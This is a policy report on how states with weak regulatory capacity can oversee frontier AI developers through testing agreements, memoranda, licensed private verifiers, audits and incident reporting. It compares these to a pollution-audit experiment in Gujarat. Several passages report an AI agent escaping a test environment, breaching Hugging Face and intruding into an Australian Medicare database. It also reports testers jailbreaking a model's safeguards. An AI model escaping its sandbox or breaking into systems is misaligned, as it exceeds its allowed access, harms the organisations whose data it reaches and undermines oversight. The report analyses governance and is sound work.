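# Public-private cooperation for overseeing frontier AI in states with weak regulatory capacity

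## What regulatory capacity is, and why partnership depends on it

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, reason, program and do many other tasks. A few private firms, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Governments oversee these firms partly through law and partly through cooperation. Some public bodies test models before release with the maker's agreement, and some governments leave part of the checking to private auditors. These arrangements developed in states that can regulate a market when they choose to. Many other states also want to use frontier models and have some say over them, but they lack the capacity to regulate, at least in this field.

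What counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, and definitions differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. It cites California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), which sets a numerical threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no numerical threshold and includes AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) as well as the models inside them. Under either approach, the firm that trains a model is its developer, and a bank, ministry or app-maker that uses the model is a deployer. Rules for deployers govern how people use a finished model, so only rules for developers can apply to the model before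 release.

### Capacity, access and the four tasks of oversight

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to find out what firms do, set rules for them and enforce those rules. It takes staff, money, legal authority and independence. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel 2010) adds that, besides resources, a government needs the efficiency to combine those held by different ministries and enough autonomy to decide against the people who will bear the costs.

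A low-capacity state lacks much of this ability in the field being regulated, however rich it is or strong in other fields. This definition is narrower than Börzel's "areas of limited statehood", which are places where the government cannot enforce binding rules. A state may collect taxes and supervise its banks competently but employ nobody who can interpret a safety test of an AI model. Börzel's argument applies to such a state only to the extent that firms see no credible threat from it in that field.

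Use access and inspection access are easily confused. Use access is the permission and means to use a model, such as an account, a working connection and the money to pay. Inspection access is the permission and means to examine the model or its developer's records beyond what ordinary users see. A government can buy use access for every school in the country without learning how the developer tested the product. Even specialists struggle to get inspection access. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate frontier models before release, depend on voluntary arrangements with developers, and Schwab and colleagues relay evaluators' reports that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Open-weight models make inspection somewhat easier. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer's continuing permission, so a government laboratory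 can study the parameters directly, though the firm keeps the training records and internal test results.

Overseeing a developer comes down to four tasks:

- getting information about what the firm has built, how it checked it, and what has gone wrong since release;
- testing the model, or the firm's claims about it, against set criteria;
- setting conditions that the firm must meet to sell or run the model in the country;
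- enforcing those conditions, by a fine, a ban, a lost contract or some other cost.

An arrangement can be judged by which of these four tasks it gets done and who does them. A state need not do all four itself. Testing can be done by an independent verifier, a private body that checks a firm against set criteria and does not belong to it. It can also be done by an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and usually has no power to punish a developer. Under regulatory reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but makes its own decision, so it does not need its own laboratory. Conditions can go into a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. Enforcement is the hardest of the four to hand over, because whoever does it must be able to penalize the firm.

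### Why weak states get less cooperation

Börzel's paper covers public goods in general, with examples from health to security, but does not cover AI. She studies arrangements in which companies or civic groups help provide a common good and no party can give another orders. They range from consultation through voluntary agreements to pure self-regulation by an industry. Enthusiasts had hoped that such arrangements could substitute for governments too weak to provide these goods. Börzel asks what makes these arrangements work.

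Cooperating with a government costs a firm money, because the firm has to negotiate with officials, share information and change its products. A firm has no general duty to serve the public at its own expense, but it will accept these costs if it expects refusal to leave it worse off. In a capable state it does expect this, since the government can unilaterally impose terms that the firm will probably like less than a deal. Political scientists call this credible threat the shadow of hierarchy. The threat also helps keep firms to a deal once they have made it. Each firm would be better off breaking the agreement while its competitors kept it, and industry associations rarely have the means to punish members who defect. Defection is riskier when the government can step in.

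A government, by contrast, has less reason to bargain with firms the more it can achieve by command. Sharing decisions with them reduces its autonomy, so it will do so only if this helps it solve problems it could not solve alone. Cooperation therefore needs what Börzel calls a "medium shadow of hierarchy", in which the state is strong enough to influence firms but still lacks something they can supply.

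In a weak state, the threat loses its force. Where parliamentary majorities are unstable and governments change often, firms also doubt that anyone will hold their competitors to the agreement. Officials fear capture, in which a regulator or inspector comes to serve the firms it oversees. This fear is reasonable, because officials without information or expertise may not be able to tell whether a firm's proposal serves the public. A government that handed over a task because it could not do it also cannot take it back when the private body does it badly.

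On this account, partnership is least likely to arise or work where governments need it most, because it tends to emerge in liberal democracies, which have the least need for it. Börzel's later paper, *How Much Statehood Does it Take* (2012), adds that even if firms were willing to cooperate, a state short of administrators, money and knowledge would be an unreliable partner because it could not keep up its side of the arrangement. For example, an offer of early access to a model is of little use to a ministry with nobody to run the tests.

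Börzel herself provides some of the evidence that the dilemma does not always hold. Transnational companies and non-governmental organisations provide public goods even where the state is too weak to compel them. She suspects that the theory looks as strong as it does partly because researchers based it on rich democracies, where a capable state was always present.

### The incentive as an inequality

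Börzel gives the firm's reasoning in words. In symbols, a firm cooperates when

c < p × S

where c is the cost of cooperating, p is the probability that a sanction follows if the firm refuses (or agrees and then cheats), and S is the size of the sanction in money, including lost sales. The probability p is itself a product. A regulator must notice the refusal or breach, then rule against the firm, then make the penalty stick, and failure at any stage brings the whole to nothing. The table works this through with invented numbers for two imaginary countries.

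| Invented figures | Large, capable market | Small, weak market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating (c) | $10 million | $1 million |
| Chance that the regulator notices | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that it then rules against the firm | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that the penalty then sticks | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of a sanction (p) | 30% | 5% |
| Size of the sanction (S) | $400 million | $5 million |
| Expected sanction (p × S) | $120 million | $0.25 million |
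| Does the firm cooperate? | Yes | No |

The small country asks for a tenth as much and still gets nothing. This is partly because of its size. The firm might earn only $5 million there, so even the strictest law could not put more than that at risk without reaching assets elsewhere. But enforcement matters too. If the regulator could enforce penalties four times in five, p would rise to 20%, the expected sanction would reach $1 million, and the firm would be indifferent between complying and not complying.

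Other approaches leave p unchanged. If ten such countries acted together and one package of cooperation served them all, $50 million would be at stake, and 5% of that is $2.5 million, well above the cost. A single country could instead lower c by asking only for documents that the firm has already prepared for a larger regulator. If that cut the cost to $100,000, even the expected sanction of $250,000 would be enough.

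It is disputed how easily a small state can rely on a large one's requirements for AI developers. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that AI rules are easy to divide by country, because a developer can keep the same expensive model everywhere and give Europe full documentation while giving other places the minimum. The other is that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customising models for each market costs too much and the European version becomes the baseline for firms that sign the code. These views can both be partly right. A small country would benefit from safeguards built into the model without extra effort, but it might not receive the documentation describing them.

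The inequality leaves out a good deal. It treats c as a pure cost, though a firm may want a government's goodwill, its contracts or a foothold in its market. If those gains outweigh the costs, c is negative and the firm will sign without being threatened. The main questions are then what it will agree to and whether it will keep its word once the gains fade. Precedent can raise c, since yielding to one small state may lead forty more to ask. Carrying out the threat also hurts the state, because blocking a model takes it away from the state's own citizens and businesses. A developer that knows this will assign a lower value to p.

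### Four substitutes for the state's threat

Pressure on the firm can also come from elsewhere. A substitute threat is pressure from some source other than the weak state, such as a foreign government or a group of large buyers, that does the work of the shadow of hierarchy. In the inequality it adds a term:

c < (p × S) + (q × L)

Here L is what the firm would lose to the outside party and q is the chance of losing it. If a firm had a 5% chance of losing foreign customers worth $40 million a year over its conduct in the small country (invented figures again), that would add $2 million to the right-hand side, and the firm would cooperate. Börzel describes four sources of such outside pressure.

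Having no rules at all can hurt firms, which gives them a reason to act themselves. A company that needs some common good for its own profits may supply it if it sees that no government will. Multinational companies in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS for this reason. Because they were protecting their profits, they tended to limit prevention and treatment to employees and their families until social pressure pushed them further.

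Outside authority can also come from foreign governments and international bodies. The state where a multinational has its headquarters can bind it by law, and international organisations can monitor standards and sometimes enforce them. Börzel thinks this pairs well with the fear of having no rules, because the fear gives firms a reason to make a commitment and the outside authority gives them a reason to keep it.

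Pressure from buyers and concern for reputation matter most when a company has a brand to protect and customers who care about the company's conduct. When campaigners name such a company as an offender, its sales suffer. Some firms also press their suppliers to meet standards, or lobby governments for stricter rules that will keep cheaper competitors out.

Local communities and peer companies can hold a company to their own norms. South African mining companies put pressure on each other because one firm's bad behaviour can lower share prices across the sector. This looks like the weakest of the four for frontier AI because a developer, unlike a mine, may have no neighbours in a country. It may employ nobody there and serve the country from a data centre on another continent.

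These pressures can undermine one another and do harm. Börzel warns that outside enforcement may lead weak governments to shed their own responsibilities and blame the international community for what goes wrong. Outside enforcement can also turn local civic groups into contractors for foreign programmes.

Börzel has shifted her emphasis on how far the substitutes free a country from needing a capable state. In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) argue that such arrangements can work even without a strong shadow of hierarchy. Two years later, Börzel observed that all four substitutes still rely on consolidated statehood somewhere. Markets need some regulation to function, foreign pressure comes from foreign states, and community pressure works best when there are institutions to respond to it. The two positions are compatible, but the later one implies that a weak state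 relying on a threat from abroad also leaves much of the choice about what to demand to foreign regulators, who have to consider their own citizens first. Börzel calls whether the substitutes suffice in practice "ultimately an empirical question" and looks to comparative case studies for the answer.

### AI governance outside the countries that host frontier developers

For AI, the record so far consists mostly of what governments have written down. Schwab and colleagues mapped this for nineteen states and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their test. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for instruments that deal with general-purpose AI or its specific risks. They coded each provision by whom it binds, its legal force, and what follows from a breach. Where a completed search found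 nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The search found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions.

Only 22% of those provisions are in binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. There are gaps in each of the four tasks.

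On information, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Outside the European Union, no binding duty now in force requires model providers to report serious incidents. Testing is the subject of 136 provisions, but only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the firm that built the model, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. The paper's abstract mentions such a duty only in the European Union, but the detailed findings also include South Korea's. In 90 of the 136, the instrument provides for self-assessment. As for conditions, 90 of the 127 prohibitions concern a use of AI and 24 a capability, so most apply only once somebody has misused a finished model.

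Enforcement is the scarcest part of regulatory capacity. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can only run tests, when developers let them, and publish. Schwab and colleagues describe this as a gap in authority rather than technical ability, which is a fair description of Britain, Canada and Japan. Those countries also have capable legislatures. Under Börzel's theory, the threat that encourages developers to cooperate would come from the legislature, so an institute without enforcement powers may still get cooperation in a strong state. The same institute in a weak state would not have that threat to support it.

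One finding is more encouraging for states with a few strong agencies. Financial supervisors issued five of the instruments or sponsored the committees behind them. None of the five is a statute, yet 15 of their 21 provisions carry some enforceable weight, because a bank that ignores its supervisor risks being penalised. In the United Arab Emirates, according to an expert consulted by the researchers, a bank that disregarded the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. This threat is a small-scale example of the shadow of hierarchy, and a country with a competent central bank can already make it. However, it applies only to deployers, because a financial supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model but has no power over the firm that trained it.

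The three African states in the sample have no binding law on general-purpose AI. Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would place duties on developers, but neither has passed, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. The mapping records the powers a body holds on paper, but not whether it has the staff, budget or skill to use them, so it covers only one part of regulatory capacity. It can also understate how much influence a regulator has over firms. Japan has no binding law in the sample either, but an expert told the researchers that firms there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

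The World Internet Conference report comes closer to measuring capacity itself. Its writers, from Chinese universities and institutes, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026, including the United States and China. They used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped the answers into 22 indicators, and placed each indicator in one of five tiers. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries reached that level for setting and updating standards, but only seven did for the indicator that combines organisation, funding, willingness to govern and the ability to implement, so publishing a standard is evidently much easier than paying people to apply it. Six countries reached that level for incident reporting, and five for control over how firms deploy AI.

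Readiness also varies with income, with high-income countries doing best overall. The upper-middle-income group and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group scored similarly, both well below the rich countries. The poorest group was especially weak in technical safety and evaluation and in assigning responsibility when something goes wrong. That fits Börzel's premise that the capacity to make threats is scarce where states are poor, but the assessment did not examine whether cooperation with firms fails there as a result. Its method also calls for caution. The writers graded their own country among others, though they disclaim any ranking. They also worked from public documents, so a government that puts little online will have scored worse than it deserves.

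Both samples contain few poor countries. Schwab and colleagues chose economies that are influential in their regions, so their sample includes India, Kenya and Nigeria but no poorer state. The World Internet Conference's bottom income group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Together the two studies cover five such countries, including India, whose market is far larger than those of the other four combined.

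## Testing agreements and independent verifiers in states that can regulate

Government testing by agreement and private auditing both developed in states that can regulate. Other countries have begun to copy the testing agreements, so it matters which parts of them depend on a strong state.

### A testing agreement from signature to findings

The United States and Britain set the pattern for public testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to advise the companies on possible safety improvements. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

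The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way before its release on 22 October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a joint report on 19 November. The US testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and most of these attempts worked against the built-in safeguards of the version they had.

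Anthropic decided when to give the institutes the model and when to release it, and the findings became public a month after customers had started using it. But the institutes ran their own tests and published the results under their own names, which gives outsiders a better source than the developer's own account.

Testing is voluntary in both countries, so a developer can legally refuse such a request, but it has reasons to accept. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company would find hard to get elsewhere, so the developer receives useful advice for free. Developers may also accept because the government might otherwise make tests compulsory, a threat known as the shadow of hierarchy. A weak state would struggle to offer such advice, let alone make a credible threat of compulsory tests.

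### Australia's and Singapore's memoranda

The agreement Anthropic signed with Australia in April 2026 provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies that include Australia's AI Safety Institute. The full text (Australian Government, 2026) does not commit Anthropic to hand over a model before release, take part in an evaluation or report an incident. It is therefore vaguer than suggested by GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), which says the agreement mirrors the company's arrangements with the US, British and Japanese institutes.

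Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Neither document binds the company. A minister who wants an evaluation could still cite the text that the chief executive signed if it mentioned one, but it does not.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed its own memorandum with Anthropic in October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety* details its terms. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, reports what Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, said about access and incidents. The table compares the two agreements, using the signed text for Australia and press accounts for Singapore.

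| Term | Australia, April 2026 | Singapore, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety exchanges | Technical exchanges to reach a shared understanding of capabilities, opportunities and risks | Technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response |
| Joint evaluations | No provision, though Anthropic promised them in its announcement | Testing and evaluation work is part of the agreement |
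| Models before release | No provision | No priority access |
| Notice of incidents | No provision | Incident response is a topic for exchanges, and Anthropic says it will share information as quickly as it responsibly can |
| Publication of test findings | No provision | No reported term |
| Research and data | Use of Anthropic's Economic Index to study effects on productivity and jobs | Anthropic plans to share research and data with the government |
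| Help with government work | Training and support for adopting AI in the public service | Training for public officers, and technical and policy advice as Singapore develops its AI rules |
| Legal force | None, and no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions | No reported term |

The main difference is over incidents. In the six months between the two signatures, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and a senior Singaporean minister called on frontier developers to share information about such events promptly. Anthropic's reply leaves the timing to the company, since it decides what counts as responsible.

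Few small states have more to offer a developer than Singapore. Its people use Anthropic's Claude nearly six times as much as its population would predict, the second-highest rate among 121 countries. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Singapore also has years of experience with testing. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* mentions joint work since 2023, including a project that probed Anthropic's models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Even so, Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. That may reflect what the government asked for as much as what the company would give, but it is a bad sign for countries with fewer customers and no stake in the firm.

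Signing an agreement also takes much less capacity than carrying it out. Australia signed in April, but in late May the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described its institute as "currently being established". Under the memorandum, Australia and Britain intend to share expertise on emerging risks and on how to test AI systems, so Australia can draw on some of the experience that its new institute lacks. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore also signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June to exchange testing practices and governance frameworks. Governments can also pool their staff for joint tests by several institutes. Kenya and Rwanda have signed agreements with Anthropic too, but they have much less support of this kind.

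### Private regulators under public licence

A government can also authorise private bodies to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the most ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on the rate of some kind of accident.
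2. It licenses private companies to act as regulators if they can show that their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but may choose which one.
4. The regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking.
5. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

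This arrangement appeals to governments because they need to understand results but do not have to know the best way to test a model. They can also replace a regulator whose methods have gone out of date.

A regulator can also win clients by being lenient. The safeguard is that the government can revoke its licence, but this works only if the government can recognise a lax regulator. That is feasible for frequent harms but much harder for rare disasters. In a hypothetical case, if a developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a strict regulator and a 2% chance under a lax one, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% under the strict regulator and 82% under the lax one. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would have almost no way of telling which kind of regulator it had licensed.

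The government would have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses, or run surprise tests on models that a private regulator had already passed. But that requires people who understand the models, and the scheme was supposed to reduce the need for them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would check that participating developers meet a heightened standard of care. Those developers would get protection from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could not sue the company for their losses over that misuse.

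Ball argues that conventional regulators would adapt too slowly to the technology. He also wants the private bodies to oversee the whole company rather than particular models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and legal thresholds written for one generation of models can miss the next. Company-wide oversight can cover research practices, security and the models a company uses only internally. Since only a few firms build frontier models, Ball thinks the law can keep track of them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity".

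For a country short of officials, that last claim is appealing. But what Ball saves in officials he makes up for in courts, because the reward for joining is protection from lawsuits, and this is worth something only where developers expect to lose them. A developer that cares only about money will join if

c < r × D

where c is the yearly cost of certification, r is the fall in the yearly chance of losing a lawsuit over misuse, and D is the damages it would have to pay. Suppose (with invented figures again) that a developer faces a 4% chance each year of having to pay $500 million. Full protection is then worth $20 million a year, which would pay for a thorough inspection. In a country where the chance is one in a thousand and the damages would be $5 million, the same protection is worth $5,000.

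Both designs rely on competition, and Ball says his contains safeguards against a race to the bottom. Hadfield and Clark's scheme requires a company that dislikes every approved body to hire one anyway or leave the market, while Ball's lets it carry on as before and accept the risk of lawsuits.

### What California and Illinois enacted

American states have enacted parts of these designs. One of California's two laws, SB 813, is linked to Ball's work through Fathom, an organisation where he was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 version, names Fathom as the bill's source. That version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the version that became law in September 2026 gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

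The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the agency designate "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its qualifications and describe its proposed tests and methods. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and decide when to suspend or end a designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The developer pays the verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

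However, developers do not have to hire a verifier, as they would under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, and they gain little if they do. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case, which is much less protection than Ball had in mind. Some developers may still want the audit because customers or insurers ask for one, or because a company that ignored a respected standard might look careless in court.

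California's other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must first register with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). To register, an auditor supplies its name, any certifications, an account of its procedures and a description of at most 500 words. The agency publishes these details and must add that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. Accountants who audit AI systems answer mainly to the state's accountancy board.

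The bill's rules on auditor independence became weaker in one respect as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final law forbids this only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor can join the company as soon as that work ends. The law does restrict movement from companies to auditors. An auditor cannot assign an employee to a company where that employee had a material role in the same subject in the previous twelve months. Auditors also cannot evaluate systems they helped build.

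Even a register of auditors costs money to run. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the July 2025 version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If only twenty auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 a year to cover the lower estimate. California may attract enough auditors to spread the cost, but a small country probably would not.

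Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, which requires audits but does not set up a licensing system for auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the audit requirement unique among American states. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls.

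The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, sets out how the audits would work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. It may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

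The auditor therefore gets real inspection access, even if the officials who rely on the report see less. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own safety framework required. The company writes that framework and decides how to measure dangerous capabilities, which thresholds to use and what to do when a model crosses one. A developer with a lenient framework could follow it and get a clean report. In terms of the four tasks of oversight, Illinois gets a good deal of information and some testing of the company's claims, but it lets the developer set many of the conditions.

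Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Every company subject to the audit has annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. If a proper audit of a frontier developer costs several million dollars, the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile. Large American companies will probably comply anyway, because openly defying a state law alarms investors and invites a tougher law (another example of the shadow of hierarchy).

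California therefore approves verifiers but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but has no approval process for auditors. A developer could hire a California-approved verifier for its Illinois audit, and the California agency must try to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere. That would come close to Hadfield and Clark's market, except that neither state judges auditors by whether their clients' models cause less harm. In both states the audited company pays the auditor. Researchers have measured how this arrangement affects honesty among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

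### The Medicare portal intrusion

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a healthcare database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion in September, and that month, Koh reports, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.

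Australia is a rich country with experienced regulators and had a signed agreement with one of OpenAI's main rivals, but it still went about three months without knowing what had happened. An organisation may find signs of an intruder in its computer logs, but the logs may not show that the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it. The developer holds the records that would link the intrusion to its agent. The delay also depends on when OpenAI itself noticed.

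The arrangements described above would have been of limited help. A test before release can show that a model is able to break into a health database, but it cannot detect a break-in after release. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic did not cover incidents and would not have applied to OpenAI. An annual audit might uncover a failure to report an incident, but perhaps only many months later.

The Illinois General Assembly's senate-passed text requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,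 or to over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if the model was undermining its developer's own controls and this materially increased catastrophic risk. An intrusion that exposed medical records but injured nobody could fall outside all of these categories.

Even an intrusion that did qualify would not trigger a notice to Australia. The developer reports to Illinois officials, who may share the report with the state's legislature and governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The provision does not mention foreign governments. So a country that hopes to rely on American disclosure laws would need an agreement to receive the reports, or its own law that the developer has reason to obey.

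Inspection by invitation is seriously limited because an institute can learn a lot about a model that a developer submits and still know nothing about what the developer's other systems are doing. Singapore sensibly responded to this limit by including incident response in its memorandum, but without a deadline or a penalty, that provision depends on the company's willingness to report incidents.

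### What each arrangement takes from the state

Private verification reduces a government's need for test engineers but increases other demands. Somebody must approve the verifiers or at least be able to recognise a bad report, and the state needs courts that can enforce its decisions. To compel developers, a state also needs a market they are unwilling to lose. Illinois has one, but a small country that copied its law word for word probably would not.

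The table lists what each arrangement needs, with California's two laws included under licensed private regulators.

| What the state must supply | Public testing by agreement | Licensed private regulators | Ball's opt-in certification | Illinois's compulsory audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Specialists who can design tests, run them and interpret the results | Enough specialists to set standards and recognise a lax regulator | Enough specialists to judge the certifying bodies | Enough specialists to understand audit and incident reports |
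| Secure facilities | Needed for work on unreleased models and classified threats | Mostly the private regulator's job | Mostly the certifying body's job | Safe storage for confidential reports, since auditors can work at the developer's premises |
| Power to license and revoke | None | Essential | Essential | None, since the developer picks the auditor |
| Courts | Not needed for the tests themselves | Needed to enforce any duty to hire a regulator and to settle disputes over revoked licences | Essential, because protection from lawsuits is the reward for joining | Needed to make the Attorney General's penalties stick |
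| A market the firm cannot afford to lose | Helpful, because it makes the threat of compulsory tests credible | Needed if hiring a regulator is compulsory | Needed in the sense that damages must be large enough to worry the firm | Needed, or the firm may leave rather than submit to an audit |

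## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Illinois lets a frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had used the same arrangement for factory pollution since 1996. In 2009 its regulator let economists change the arrangement for about half the eligible plants in two regions. The economists had independent staff repeat the auditors' measurements, so *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) could compare the pollution that auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

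### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court thought inspections were failing, so it ordered plants with high pollution potential to also submit a yearly audit. Each of these plants hired an audit firm, which had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board.

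The court added safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

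The audits had little credibility. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

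### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants, most of them textile factories, that were eligible for these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
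- A central pool, for which the researchers had raised the money, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would take place.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

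To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They then averaged these scores, giving water and air equal weight. A score of zero meant the auditor and back-checker agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told to expect these checks. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants.

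### Reported and re-measured pollution

The gap between auditors' reports and back-checks was clearest for dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks put the share at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just under the limit, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The back-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had adjusted their equipment to meet the limit exactly.

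Across all pollutants, back-checks at plants under the old system found 56% of readings within the limit. Auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors at reformed plants still put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The same firms reported differently under the two systems, so the change was not simply a result of better auditors moving to the reformed plants. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an old-system plant. The firms evidently knew how to audit honestly and did so more often when the terms changed.

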